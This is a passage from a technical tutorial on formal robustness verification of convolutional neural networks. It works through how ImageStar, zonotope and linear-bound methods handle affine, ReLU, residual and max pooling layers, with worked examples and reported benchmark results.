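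Average pooling of the same image gives (0 + 4 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.25 for the anchor and 1/4 for the generator. The output is 2.25 + 0.25α, which ranges from 1.75 to 2.75.

### Why the outputs must share their variables

As α changes, the pair (1 + α, α) moves along a line segment from (−1, −2) to (3, 2). Interval arithmetic, the simplest way of propagating a set, keeps only the range of each number, here [−1, 3] and [−2, 2]. Both ranges are correct, but together they describe a rectangle that also contains the point (−1, 2). No image produces this point, because a first output of −1 requires α = −2 and a second output of 2 requires α = 2.

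The error shows up in the next layer, for example if that layer subtracts the second output from the first. The ImageStar gives (1 + α) − α = 1, the only possible value, whereas interval arithmetic gives the range from −1 − 2 = −3 to 3 − (−2) = 5. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, illustrate the problem with x − x. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] instead of 0. They note that convolutional and fully connected layers create many such relations between outputs, because each input contributes to several of them.

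Such errors can multiply with depth. Consider a layer that turns (p, q) into (p + q, p − q), where p and q each lie in [−1, 1]. Two of these layers in a row give (2p, 2q), so the true ranges double. Interval arithmetic doubles the ranges at every layer, so it quadruples them over two layers. After ten layers, the true range of each number is [−32, 32], while interval arithmetic gives [−1024, 1024].

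Zonotopes also preserve these links, because all the numbers in the array share the same generators, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes. An affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, by the same argument as for ImageStars. The extra constraints an ImageStar allows therefore help in these layers only if the input set needs them.

### Padding, stride and dilation

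Convolutional layers have a few settings that affect which pixels each output reads. Padding surrounds the array with a border, usually of zeros, so that filters can also be centred on the edge pixels. The stride is the number of positions by which a filter moves between one output and the next. Dilation spreads the filter's weights apart, so that with a dilation of 2 a 2 × 2 filter reads the four corners of a 3 × 3 block. For an n × n array, an f × f filter, padding p on each side, stride s and dilation D, the output has

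⌊(n + 2p − D(f − 1) − 1)/s⌋ + 1

positions in each direction, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

None of these settings depends on the pixel values, so the layer remains affine and the lemma applies. The verifier must use the same settings for the anchor and every generator. If the border has a nonzero constant value, the verifier pads the anchor with that value and the generators with zeros, for the same reason as with the bias.

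In the original example by Tran and colleagues, the image is 4 × 4 and the disturbed pixel is the second one in the top row. A 2 × 2 filter with stride 2 divides the image into four blocks, so only one of the four outputs depends on α. With stride 1, there are nine outputs, and the filter covers the disturbed pixel for two of them. With stride 1 and a one-pixel border of zeros, there are 25 outputs, and the filter covers the disturbed pixel for four of them.

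### Fully connected layers and batch normalisation

A fully connected layer treats the array as one column of numbers. The verifier rearranges the anchor and each generator into columns, using the same pixel order, then multiplies each column by the weight matrix and adds the bias to the anchor.

A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, so a verifier can convert the whole network into an equivalent fully connected one before it starts. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) does this. The conversion is exact, but the matrices can be enormous if the program stores all their zeros. VGG16's first convolutional layer has 64 filters of size 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728 weights. As a full matrix from 150,528 inputs to 3,211,264 outputs, it would have about 480 billion entries. NNV avoids this by convolving the anchor and the generators as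 images. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* gives this as the main reason for keeping their spatial structure.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel so that its values have a similar spread throughout the network. Once training is over, the layer uses a fixed mean μ and variance σ² for each channel, together with a learned scale γ and a learned offset β. It computes

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

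where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the size of the disturbance. Writing a for γ/√(σ² + ε), the new anchor is a(c − μ) + β and the new generators are avᵢ. Suppose the channel with values 1 + α has μ = 1, √(σ² + ε) = 2, γ = 3 and β = 0.5. Then a is 1.5 and the output is 0.5 + 1.5α. During training the layer normally computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images, so it isn't affine and the lemma doesn't apply.

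One can also merge batch normalisation into the convolution before it by multiplying each filter's weights by a and changing its bias from b to a(b − μ) + β. The merged and unmerged versions are the same function in real-number arithmetic, but their outputs may differ in the last digits on a computer because each operation rounds its result.

The lemma is exact only in real arithmetic, so a verifier that ignores rounding computes slightly wrong anchors and generators. PyRAT, a tool by Lemesle and colleagues, can account for this by rounding every operation in the most pessimistic direction, but users can turn this mode off for speed. The verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) replaces each coefficient with a small interval and also covers the rounding errors of the network itself, whose sums can depend on the order of addition.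 This doubles the verifier's memory use and more than doubles the number of operations.

Apart from rounding, applying an affine layer to the set takes about as much computation as running the layer on m + 1 images, one for the anchor and one for each of the m generators. When Tran and colleagues timed the layers of VGG19, the convolutional and fully connected layers took little of the total time. The five max pooling layers and 18 ReLU layers took most of it because they required solving many linear programs. However, that input set had only one generator, and with thousands of generators the affine layers take substantial time too.

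The lemma also requires the weights to be fixed numbers. If a weight w may vary as well as a pixel x, the output contains the product wx, which is not linear in w and x together. ModelStar, an extension of NNV that Tumlin and colleagues describe, covers networks whose weights vary within intervals, for example because a compressed model stores them with fewer digits. If the input is one fixed image and only one layer's weights vary, ModelStar computes that layer's outputs exactly, since they are linear in the weights. If several layers have varying weights, it over-approximates the outputs.

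### Residual connections

A residual network contains blocks that pass an array x through two branches and add the results. Usually one branch applies several layers, which together compute a function F, and the other leaves x unchanged, so the block outputs x + F(x).

Suppose first that F is affine. If x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, the other branch gives F(x) = c′ + α₁u₁ + … + αₘuₘ with the same coefficients, because both branches start from the same image. The sum is

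(c + c′) + α₁(v₁ + u₁) + … + αₘ(vₘ + uₘ), with Cα ≤ d.

The verifier therefore adds the two anchors, adds the generators in matching pairs and keeps the constraints. The result is exact.

The sum of the two branches would not be exact if the verifier treated them as unrelated sets. Let x = 1 + α with α between −2 and 2, and let F(x) = 1 − x/2, which is 0.5 − 0.5α. The true sum is 1.5 + 0.5α, which lies between 0.5 and 2.5. If the second branch gets its own variable α′, the sum becomes 1.5 + α − 0.5α′, which ranges from −1.5 to 4.5. This range is three times as wide and includes negative values that cannot occur.

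The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all sums of a member of one and a member of the other. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that, for zonotopes, you compute it by adding the centres and concatenating the lists of generators. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, taking the Minkowski sum of their output sets is sound because the result contains the true sum for every image. However, the result also includes sums of the first branch's output for one image and the second branch's output for another. It is exact only in special cases, such as when one branch is constant over the set of images.

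Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in physical systems, in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*. They give each variable an identification number. Before adding two sets, the program merges their lists of numbers, so that a variable that occurs in both sets remains a single variable. One of their examples adds each point (p, q) in the square [−1, 1]² to its transformed version (p − q, p + q). The exact sum is a parallelogram with area 20, whereas the Minkowski sum is an octagon with area 28.

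A verifier must also align the variables when a branch contains ReLU layers, because over-approximating those layers adds new predicate variables. A variable added in one branch gets an all-zero generator in the other. The original variables must still match across the branches, and the sum must satisfy the constraints from both. The addition then introduces no error beyond any error from the ReLU approximations. Tumlin and colleagues report that NNV3 proved a small residual network on MNIST robust for all 25 test images they tried, with disturbances of up to 8 grey levels.

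Some networks join branches by stacking their channels instead of adding them. The verifier stacks the anchors and the matching generators in the same way, which is also exact if the branches keep the same variables.

### How a local disturbance spreads

A generator for one pixel starts with a single non-zero entry. With stride 1, a 3 × 3 convolution passes the disturbance on to the pixel's own position and its eight neighbours. In each channel, the new generator is just a copy of the filter's weights around that position, rotated by 180 degrees. The next 3 × 3 layer extends the affected square by one position on every side, and so does each layer after it. After k layers, the disturbance reaches at most

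(2k + 1)²

positions, though it can affect all the channels there. It reaches fewer if the pixel is near an edge or if some weights are zero. Assuming that padding keeps the array the same size, the affected share is at most:

| Layers | Positions | Share of a 28 × 28 array | Share of a 224 × 224 array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 25 | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 121 | 15% | 0.24% |
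| 10 | 441 | 56% | 0.88% |

Convolution spreads a disturbance in a p × p patch to at most (p + 2k)² positions. ReLU and batch normalisation act on each position separately, so they don't spread it further. A fully connected layer can spread it to every output, because each output can depend on every input. A uniform brightness change affects every position from the start, since its one generator is non-zero everywhere.

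Müller and colleagues trace the same connections backwards, from an output to the inputs it depends on. If an output depends on a square of width w in one layer, it depends on a square of width (w − 1)s + f in the layer before, where s is the stride and f the filter width. For 3 × 3 filters with stride 1, the widths are 3, 5, 7 and so on, the same as in the forward direction. With stride 2, they are 3, 7 and 15, whereas in the forward direction one pixel never affects more than 2 × 2 positions, however many such layers follow. But each layer shrinks the array to about a quarter of its size, so those four positions soon make up a large part of it.

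Implementations can skip positions where a generator's output is zero. VGG16 begins with two 3 × 3 convolutions of stride 1 on a 224 × 224 image. For a generator with one non-zero pixel, the second layer's output is non-zero in at most 25 of 50,176 positions, so computing only those takes about a two-thousandth of the work. The set's single anchor still needs the full computation.

*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, flattens the generators into lists that store each non-zero number with its position, and runs convolution and average pooling directly on these lists. Flattening hides which pixels are neighbours, so StarV shifts the stored positions to line up the pixels that each filter reads, without rebuilding the images.

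Such lists are slow on graphics processors, which work best when they perform the same operation on many numbers stored next to each other, so Müller and colleagues chose a different layout. Their verifier works backwards and stores the coefficients for each output as a small solid block covering only the square on which that output depends. The block may contain a few zeros, but the processor can handle it with ordinary matrix arithmetic. At a residual block, the verifier follows both branches back to where they split, aligns the two squares, which may differ in size, and adds the coefficients for each neuron.

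## How ReLU layers split or relax the set

After a convolutional or fully connected layer, every number x in the array is a linear function of the predicate variables plus a constant:

x = a + g₁α₁ + … + gₘαₘ.

Here a is the anchor's entry at that position, and g₁, …, gₘ are the generators' entries. The effect of the next ReLU layer depends on the range [l, u] of x. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves x unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0 for every image in the set, so the verifier sets that position to 0 in the anchor and in every generator. Both steps are exact and don't change the constraints.

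Only unstable neurons, with l < 0 < u, cause difficulty, because their output equals x for some images and 0 for others. In the running example, the two filters gave (1 + α, α) with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, so both neurons are unstable. As α rises, the output of the ReLU layer stays at (0, 0) until α = −1, then moves to (1, 0) at α = 0 and on to (3, 2) at α = 2. The layer never produces (1.5, 1), the point halfway between (0, 0) and (3, 2), because a first output of 1.5 requires α = 0.5, which makes the second output 0.5. The true output set is therefore not convex, and no single ImageStar can represent it exactly, so a verifier has to use several ImageStars or accept one that is larger than the true set.

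### Splitting at an unstable neuron

The exact method processes the neurons one at a time. At an unstable neuron it makes two copies of the ImageStar and adds one inequality to each:

- The positive copy gets x ≥ 0, written as −g₁α₁ − … − gₘαₘ ≤ a. Its anchor and generators stay the same.
- The negative copy gets x ≤ 0, written as g₁α₁ + … + gₘαₘ ≤ −a. The verifier then sets this position to 0 in its anchor and generators.

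Images with x = 0 belong to both copies, which is harmless because ReLU outputs 0 for them either way. Tran and colleagues call this operation stepReLU. Their 2020 ImageStar paper illustrates it with a pixel of value −1 + α, which is non-negative when α ≥ 1, but the paper misprints this condition as α ≤ 1.

The split is exact because the ReLU input x is linear in the predicate variables, so the condition on its sign is another row of Cα ≤ d, and ReLU is linear on each side of that condition. The split also doesn't change what the predicate variables represent, so the constraints of each piece describe exactly which input images lead to it.

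In the example, splitting at the first neuron gives (1 + α, α) for α from −1 to 2, and (0, α) for α from −2 to −1. The second neuron is still unstable in the first of these pieces, which splits again at α = 0. In the other piece α is always negative, so the second output is simply 0. The result is three ImageStars:

| Sign of 1 + α | Sign of α | Values of α | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | −2 to −1 | (0, 0) |
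| positive | negative | −1 to 0 | (1 + α, 0) |
| positive | positive | 0 to 2 | (1 + α, α) |
| negative | positive | none | – |

The fourth sign pattern would need α ≤ −1 and α ≥ 0 at once, so that piece is empty.

Splitting by sign is older than ImageStars. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) showed that a ReLU layer turns a union of polyhedra, which are sets with flat sides, into another union of polyhedra. Splitting also works with other descriptions of the set. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, store a set's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces. A neuron is unstable if its input is negative at one corner and positive at another, which their code can check without solving a linear program. The disadvantage is that a set can have many corners. A box in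 which 15 pixels vary has 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

### How many pieces there are

Each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, so a network with N ReLU neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ pieces. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with a set that spans all four quadrants of the plane and becomes four separate pieces after two ReLUs.

The actual number of pieces is usually much lower because most sign patterns match no point in the set. With a single generator, the set of coefficients is an interval, and each neuron in the first ReLU layer can cut it at no more than one point, so N neurons produce at most N + 1 pieces. For example, if one channel of one pixel changes, the change affects at most 9 positions in each of the 64 channels of VGG16's first convolutional layer, or 576 values. The ReLU layer can then produce at most 577 pieces, far fewer than the 2⁵⁷⁶ possible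 sign patterns.

With m generators, each neuron's sign condition cuts the m-dimensional space of coefficients along a flat surface. By a standard result in geometry, N such cuts produce at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + … + (N choose m)

regions, where the last term is the number of ways of choosing m cuts out of N. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six ReLU layers of 50 neurons. For one layer the formula gives about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sign patterns. The next layer can cut each region again, so the bounds multiply. Over six layers they reach about 10³⁸, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still hopelessly large.

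The counts observed in practice are even smaller. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, report 338,600 pieces for one property of one ACAS Xu network. In their 2019 paper on stars, Tran and colleagues got 421 stars for another. But for an ACAS Xu property that covers the entire input space, Bak and colleagues' program processed hundreds of millions of pieces over 5,948 seconds before it found a violation.

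The pieces don't depend on one another, so separate processor cores can work on them. Tran and colleagues needed 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten for the network that produced 421 stars.

The order in which a verifier processes the pieces also matters. It can carry all the pieces through one layer before starting the next, or follow one piece to the output before returning for the others. Bak and colleagues compared the two orders on 180 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. Going layer by layer solved about 90 problems, while following one piece at a time solved about 120. The gain came mainly from networks that violate the property, because the verifier can stop as soon as one piece reaches a forbidden output. When the property holds, the verifier has to examine every piece, and the two orders took similar time. Following one piece at a time also needs less memory,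 because the verifier stores fewer unfinished pieces at once.

### The triangle relaxation

Instead of splitting the set, a verifier can keep one ImageStar and enlarge it. The graph of an unstable neuron's output against its input x runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing this bent line is the triangle with corners at those three points.

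Two sides of the triangle lie along the graph itself and give the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least x. The third side joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), and its height at x is u(x − l)/(u − l). Writing β for the output, the three conditions are

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x, and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The verifier makes β a new predicate variable. It sets the neuron's position to 0 in the anchor and all existing generators, then adds a generator that is 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. Because x is linear in the existing predicate variables, the three conditions are linear inequalities, and the result is again an ImageStar. For every image in the set, the true output satisfies all three conditions, so the new set contains every possible output and the method is sound. The verifier needs l and u, and if it uses quickly computed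 estimates that are too wide, the triangle grows but still contains the graph.

For the first neuron of the example, x = 1 + α, l = −1 and u = 3. The upper limit is 3(2 + α)/4 = 1.5 + 0.75α. For the second neuron, x = α, l = −2 and u = 2, which gives 2(α + 2)/4 = 1 + 0.5α. The relaxed set therefore consists of all pairs (β₁, β₂) for which some α between −2 and 2 satisfies

```
β₁ ≥ 0      β₁ ≥ 1 + α      β₁ ≤ 1.5 + 0.75α
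β₂ ≥ 0      β₂ ≥ α          β₂ ≤ 1 + 0.5α
```

At α = −1, these conditions allow any β₁ from 0 to 0.75 and any β₂ from 0 to 0.5. The relaxed set therefore contains (0, 0.5), although the true output at α = −1 is (0, 0). No other image produces (0, 0.5) either, because the second output is positive only when the first is greater than 1.

The false point (0, 0.5) arises because the method relaxes each neuron separately, not because it uses a convex set. The smallest convex set containing all the true outputs is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 2), which excludes the point. Each neuron's triangle is the tightest possible for that neuron, but together these triangles lose part of the relationship between the two outputs.

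Each unstable neuron adds one predicate variable and three constraints. The example starts with one variable and two constraints and ends with three variables and eight constraints. Splitting adds no variables, and its three pieces have only three or four constraints each. If the input set has m₀ variables and n₀ constraints, the relaxed set for a network with N ReLU neurons has at most m₀ + N variables and n₀ + 3N constraints, so its size grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of neurons. It can still need a lot of memory because each new variable adds a generator image.

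Methods based on zonotopes or linear bounds use looser rules for unstable neurons than these three constraints. NNV also has a looser option, the relaxed star, with a parameter that controls how much further the set may grow. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, the relaxed star contains the ordinary over-approximation, which contains the exact set.

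### How errors build up over layers

Suppose the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. The true difference is 0 for α up to −1, rises to 1 at α = 0 and stays there, so its range is [0, 1]. In the relaxed set, the difference ranges from 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, at α = −1, to 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, at α = 0. The relaxation doubles the width of the range and adds negative values.

If another ReLU follows, its neuron is stable because its input is never negative. But the verifier's bounds on that input are l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and relaxes it with a triangle as well. The triangle's upper limit is 0.375 + 0.75x, which allows an output of up to 0.375 when x is 0. This adds error even at α = −2, where both earlier triangles have shrunk to the correct value and the true output is 0.

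Wider input ranges also enlarge the triangles for neurons that really are unstable. The error is greatest at x = 0, where the upper limit is −lu/(u − l) and the true output is 0. Doubling both l and u doubles this error. Wider ranges in one layer therefore cause larger errors in the next, which widen the ranges further. Yang and colleagues describe the accumulation as exponential.

On ACAS Xu, a single relaxed set is therefore a poor substitute for splitting. Bak and colleagues found that NNV's relaxation proved only 68 of the 180 problems, though some of the others could not have been proved by any method because the network violates the property. Their optimised splitting program settled all 180, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. Relaxation was only slightly faster on the 68 problems it proved, where the largest difference was 1.2 seconds against 3.1 for splitting. These networks have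 only five inputs, however, which keeps the number of pieces low. An image disturbance with hundreds of generators can produce far more.

### Splitting some neurons and relaxing others

Bak (2020) points out in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that a verifier can choose separately for each unstable neuron whether to split the set or relax it with a triangle, and that neither choice is always best.

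Suppose the margin in the example is y₁ − y₂ + 0.25, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the ReLU layer. The true margin is never below 0.25, so the network is robust. With both neurons relaxed, the lower bound is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 and the proof fails. Now split only the first neuron:

- For α from −2 to −1, the output is (0, 0) and the margin is 0.25.
- For α from −1 to 2, the first output is exactly 1 + α. The second neuron's range has narrowed to [−1, 2], so its upper limit is now 2(1 + α)/3. The margin is at least (1 + α)/3 + 0.25, which is never below 0.25.

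Splitting only the first neuron proves robustness with two pieces instead of three. The split removes the error at that neuron and tightens the triangle at the second. Splitting the second neuron and relaxing the first works equally well in this example.

The general procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier relaxes every unstable neuron and tries to prove the property. If that fails, it takes a point of the relaxed set that violates the property, reads the input image from the original predicate variables, and runs the network on that image. If the network misclassifies it, the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier splits a neuron and repeats the procedure on both pieces. Every split removes one relaxation and the network has finitely many neurons, so the procedure eventually gives an answer, which makes it complete. *Branch and Bound for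 Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that earlier verification methods are special cases of this framework.

The star-based tool nnenum tries fast over-approximations first and splits ReLUs when these don't prove the property. *nnenum* (2021) reports that applying this idea directly makes verification slower, because over-approximation errors cascade through the network. The tool therefore depends on careful optimisation.

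The verifier must also choose which neuron to split. According to *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025), nnenum replaces the earliest relaxation with an exact step. One advantage is that everything before that neuron is exact, so if the neuron's range is exact too, both pieces contain real images. A later neuron may appear unstable when it is not, like the one that computed the difference above. Splitting it would create a piece with negative inputs that no image can produce, and the verifier would waste time on that piece.

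Link's own method, also based on stars, looks for the relaxation that introduced the spurious counterexample. In the example, the failed proof gives the point α = −1 with outputs (0, 0.5). The true outputs there are (0, 0), so the error comes from relaxing the second neuron. Link's method would therefore split the second neuron, whereas the earliest-first rule would split the first.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, apply a similar idea to a verifier based on linear bounds. They argue that the width of a neuron's range can be a misleading guide to which neuron to split. Suppose two neurons have the same influence on the margin, the first with range [−2, 18] and the second with range [−4, 4]. A rule based on width would split the first. But suppose that at the spurious counterexample the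 first neuron's input is 8 and the second's is 0. The first neuron's upper limit is then 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, only 1 above its true output of 8, while the second's is 2, which is 2 above its true output of 0. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes twice as much error at the counterexample. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, choosing neurons this way took fewer splits and less time than established rules.

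A verifier can also split the input set directly and recompute all the ranges for each part. Earlier methods of this kind divide the range of one input dimension, such as a pixel. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, allow cuts in any direction, so that a cut can fix the behaviour of a chosen neuron. In the first ReLU layer, this is the same cut that an ImageStar split makes, because the condition 1 + α ≥ 0 divides both the output set and the original images at α = −1.

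## How max pooling splits or relaxes the set

A max pooling layer outputs the largest number in each small window of the array. Different images in the set can have their largest number at different pixels. In the example image, with rows (0, 4) and (2, 3), the top-right pixel is 4 + α, where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. A 2 × 2 window over this image outputs max(4 + α, 3), which equals 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and the bottom-right pixel's value, 3, when α < −1.

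Max pooling, like ReLU, is piecewise linear. But ReLU compares one number with zero, while max pooling compares all the numbers in a window with each other, and any of them may depend on the predicate variables.

### One copy of the set for each possible maximum

The exact method of Tran and colleagues treats one window at a time:

1. Find the candidates, meaning the pixels that are the largest in the window for at least one image in the set.
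2. Make one copy of the ImageStar for each candidate xᵢ, and add the inequality xᵢ ≥ xⱼ for every other candidate xⱼ.
3. In each copy, use the candidate's anchor and generator entries as the entries of the pooled array at that position.

In the example, the pixels with values 0 and 2 can never be the largest, because the bottom-right pixel is always 3. Either of the other two pixels can be the largest, so max pooling splits the set into two copies. One copy has the constraint α ≤ −1 and the output 3, and the other has the constraint α ≥ −1 and the output 4 + α. As with ReLU, the split is exact because each comparison is linear in the predicate variables.

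To find the candidates, the verifier first estimates the range of each pixel and discards any pixel whose upper bound lies below another's lower bound. It then solves linear programs for the remaining pixels, because two pixels can have overlapping ranges even when one is always larger. If the brightness of the whole example image changes by α, the two right-hand pixels are 4 + α and 3 + α. Their ranges, [2, 6] and [1, 5], overlap, but the top pixel is always larger by 1. The window therefore has only one candidate and needs no split.

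In the worst case, every pixel of every window is a candidate. With p₁ × p₂ windows and an output of h × w positions in each of n channels, one ImageStar can turn into as many as

(p₁p₂)^(h·w·n)

In the worst case, exact max pooling splits the set four ways for each 2 × 2 window, because any of the four pixels could be the maximum. A 4 × 4 grey image has four windows, so it can produce 4⁴ = 256 ImageStars. A 28 × 28 array has 196 windows and can produce 4¹⁹⁶, or about 10¹¹⁸. This is still only the square root of 2⁷⁸⁴, the worst case for a ReLU layer on the same array.

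As with ReLU, a set with few generators splits into far fewer pieces. With one generator, the maximum of four linear functions of α has at most three bends, so the four windows of the 4 × 4 image can cut the range of α at no more than 12 points, giving at most 13 pieces instead of 256. In Tran and colleagues' 4 × 4 example, only one pixel varies and only its window has two candidates for the maximum, so the layer produces two ImageStars.

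### Keeping a single ImageStar

The over-approximate method adds a new predicate variable β, with its own generator, for each window that has more than one candidate, just as the triangle relaxation does for each unstable neuron. The value of β must be at least as large as every candidate and no larger than the window's upper bound. In the example, the constraints are

β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3, and β ≤ 6.

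The true maximum always satisfies these conditions, so the method is sound. A window with a single candidate needs no new variable and remains exact. Each new variable comes with at most p₁p₂ + 1 constraints, or five for a 2 × 2 window.

The lower limits follow the true maximum exactly, but the upper limit of 6 is the same for every α. At α = −2, the window's true output is 3, and the relaxed set allows anything from 3 to 6. The tightest convex enclosure has a sloping upper limit, the straight line from the true value 3 at α = −2 to the true value 6 at α = 2:

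β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α.

In the (α, β) plane, the region between the lower and upper limits has an area of 7.5 with the flat limit and 1.5 with the sloping one.

This difference can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the margin is 5.5 + α − β. Its true minimum is 0.5, at α = −2. With the sloping limit, the margin is at least 1 + 0.25α, which is never below 0.5, so the proof succeeds. With the flat limit, the lower bound is 5.5 − 2 − 6 = −2.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

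With one predicate variable, the tightest upper bound is easy to find. In general, it depends on the window's maximum at every corner of the set, and there can be too many corners to check. Practical methods therefore use a good sloping bound that is quick to compute.

### Writing the maximum with ReLUs

One way to get a sloping limit is to write the maximum of two numbers as

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

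In the example, this gives 3 + ReLU(1 + α). The triangle for this ReLU has the upper limit 1.5 + 0.75α, as calculated in the previous section. Adding 3 gives 4.5 + 0.75α, the tightest possible limit.

For larger windows, the formula is applied first to two pixels, then to the result and the third pixel, and so on. Any complete verifier for ReLU networks can handle max pooling this way. But a relaxation can lose precision along the chain because it encloses each ReLU separately. For example, if the three candidates are α, −2α and 0.5, with α between −1 and 1, the true maximum at α = 1 is 1, but comparing them in this order with triangle relaxations allows values up to 1.25. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes multi-neuron relaxations, which avoid some of this loss by enclosing several neurons of a layer together.

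*CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines the chain with triangle relaxations and a fast method for bounding the resulting linear program without solving it exactly. To save time, it estimates the range of each difference a − b by subtracting the range of b from the range of a. This interval arithmetic ignores any variables that a and b share, so the estimated range can be too wide.

Even so, CAPM did well on small colour images. On one CIFAR-10 network with disturbances of up to 0.0024, it proved 87.5 per cent of the correctly classified images robust. The zonotope verifier DeepZ proved 1 per cent, DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, proved 25 per cent, and PRIMA, which uses multi-neuron relaxations, proved 26 per cent. The MNIST results were less one-sided. On the largest network, CAPM proved 73 per cent, while DeepPoly and PRIMA each proved 86 per cent. CAPM was faster, though, taking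 338 seconds per image compared with 1,493 for DeepPoly and 5,560 for PRIMA. Bai and colleagues also report a large advantage over α,β-CROWN, but their comparison leaves out branch and bound, which is much of that verifier's strength. They counted every image that needed this step as unproved because it took too much memory or time.

### Tighter linear bounds

A verifier based on linear bounds gives each output one linear lower limit and one linear upper limit. If no pixel is certain to be the largest, DeepPoly uses the pixel with the highest lower bound as the lower limit and the window's highest upper bound as the upper limit. In the example, these limits are 3 and 6. They are looser than the ImageStar's because only one candidate limits β from below.

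Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a sloping upper limit called MaxLin. Let x₁ be the pixel with the highest upper bound u₁, let l₁ be its lower bound, and let u₂ be the second-highest upper bound in the window. Unless x₁ is certain to be the largest, the upper limit is

u₂ + (u₁ − u₂)(x₁ − l₁)/(u₁ − l₁).

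The upper limit equals u₂ when x₁ is at its lowest and u₁ when x₁ is at its highest. In the example, it is 3 + 3(2 + α)/4, which is again 4.5 + 0.75α. The lower limit is the value of the pixel whose range has the highest midpoint, and in the example that value is 4 + α.

Ti-Lin, a method that Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, can use two pixels in its upper limit. It gives the same limits as MaxLin in the running example:

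| Method | Lower limit on β | Upper limit on β | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest convex enclosure | 4 + α and 3 | 4.5 + 0.75α | 1.5 |
| MaxLin and Ti-Lin | 4 + α | 4.5 + 0.75α | 2 |
| Zonotope, using the ReLU formula | 3.75 + 0.75α | 4.5 + 0.75α | 3 |
| ImageStar | 4 + α and 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| DeepPoly | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The zonotope's two limits must be parallel because it covers the error with a single new coefficient that ranges freely over [−1, 1]. An ImageStar's limits need not be parallel, so it could add the MaxLin limit as an extra inequality and keep all its own lower limits. In this example, that would give the tightest enclosure.

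MaxLin and Ti-Lin differ in other windows. Suppose four pixels, x₁ to x₄, have the ranges [0, 4], [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. MaxLin's upper limit is 2 + 0.5x₁, and Ti-Lin's is 1 + 0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂. Ti-Lin's limit is tighter when all the pixels are 0 (1 versus 2), but MaxLin's is tighter when x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2 (4 versus 5). Both limits average 3 over all pixel values in these ranges, so which one gives the better final bound depends on the surrounding layers.

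Xiao, Ma and colleagues replaced only the pooling rule in existing verifiers with MaxLin, and searched for the largest disturbance at which each verifier could still prove robustness. On a five-layer MNIST network, the average over ten images rose from 0.0129 with the rule of an earlier tool, CNN-Cert, to 0.0271 with MaxLin, or from about 3.3 to 6.9 grey levels. This gain of 110.6 per cent was the largest in their tests. The gains over DeepPoly reached 62.2 per cent, and those over 3DCertify, a slower tool that searches for a good upper limit, reached 39.9 per cent. On the CIFAR-10 networks run with CNN-Cert, however, the proved disturbance of each pixel stayed below half a grey level even with MaxLin.

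Xiao, Chen and colleagues instead counted how many correctly classified images each verifier could prove robust at a fixed disturbance. These are some of their results:

| Network | Verifier | Its own pooling rule | With MaxLin | With Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers | DeepPoly | 38.4% | – | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 5 layers | α,β-CROWN | 9.1% | 68.7% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | α,β-CROWN | 7.1% | 57.1% | 85.7% |
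| MNIST, 7 layers | α,β-CROWN | 0% | 0% | 0% |

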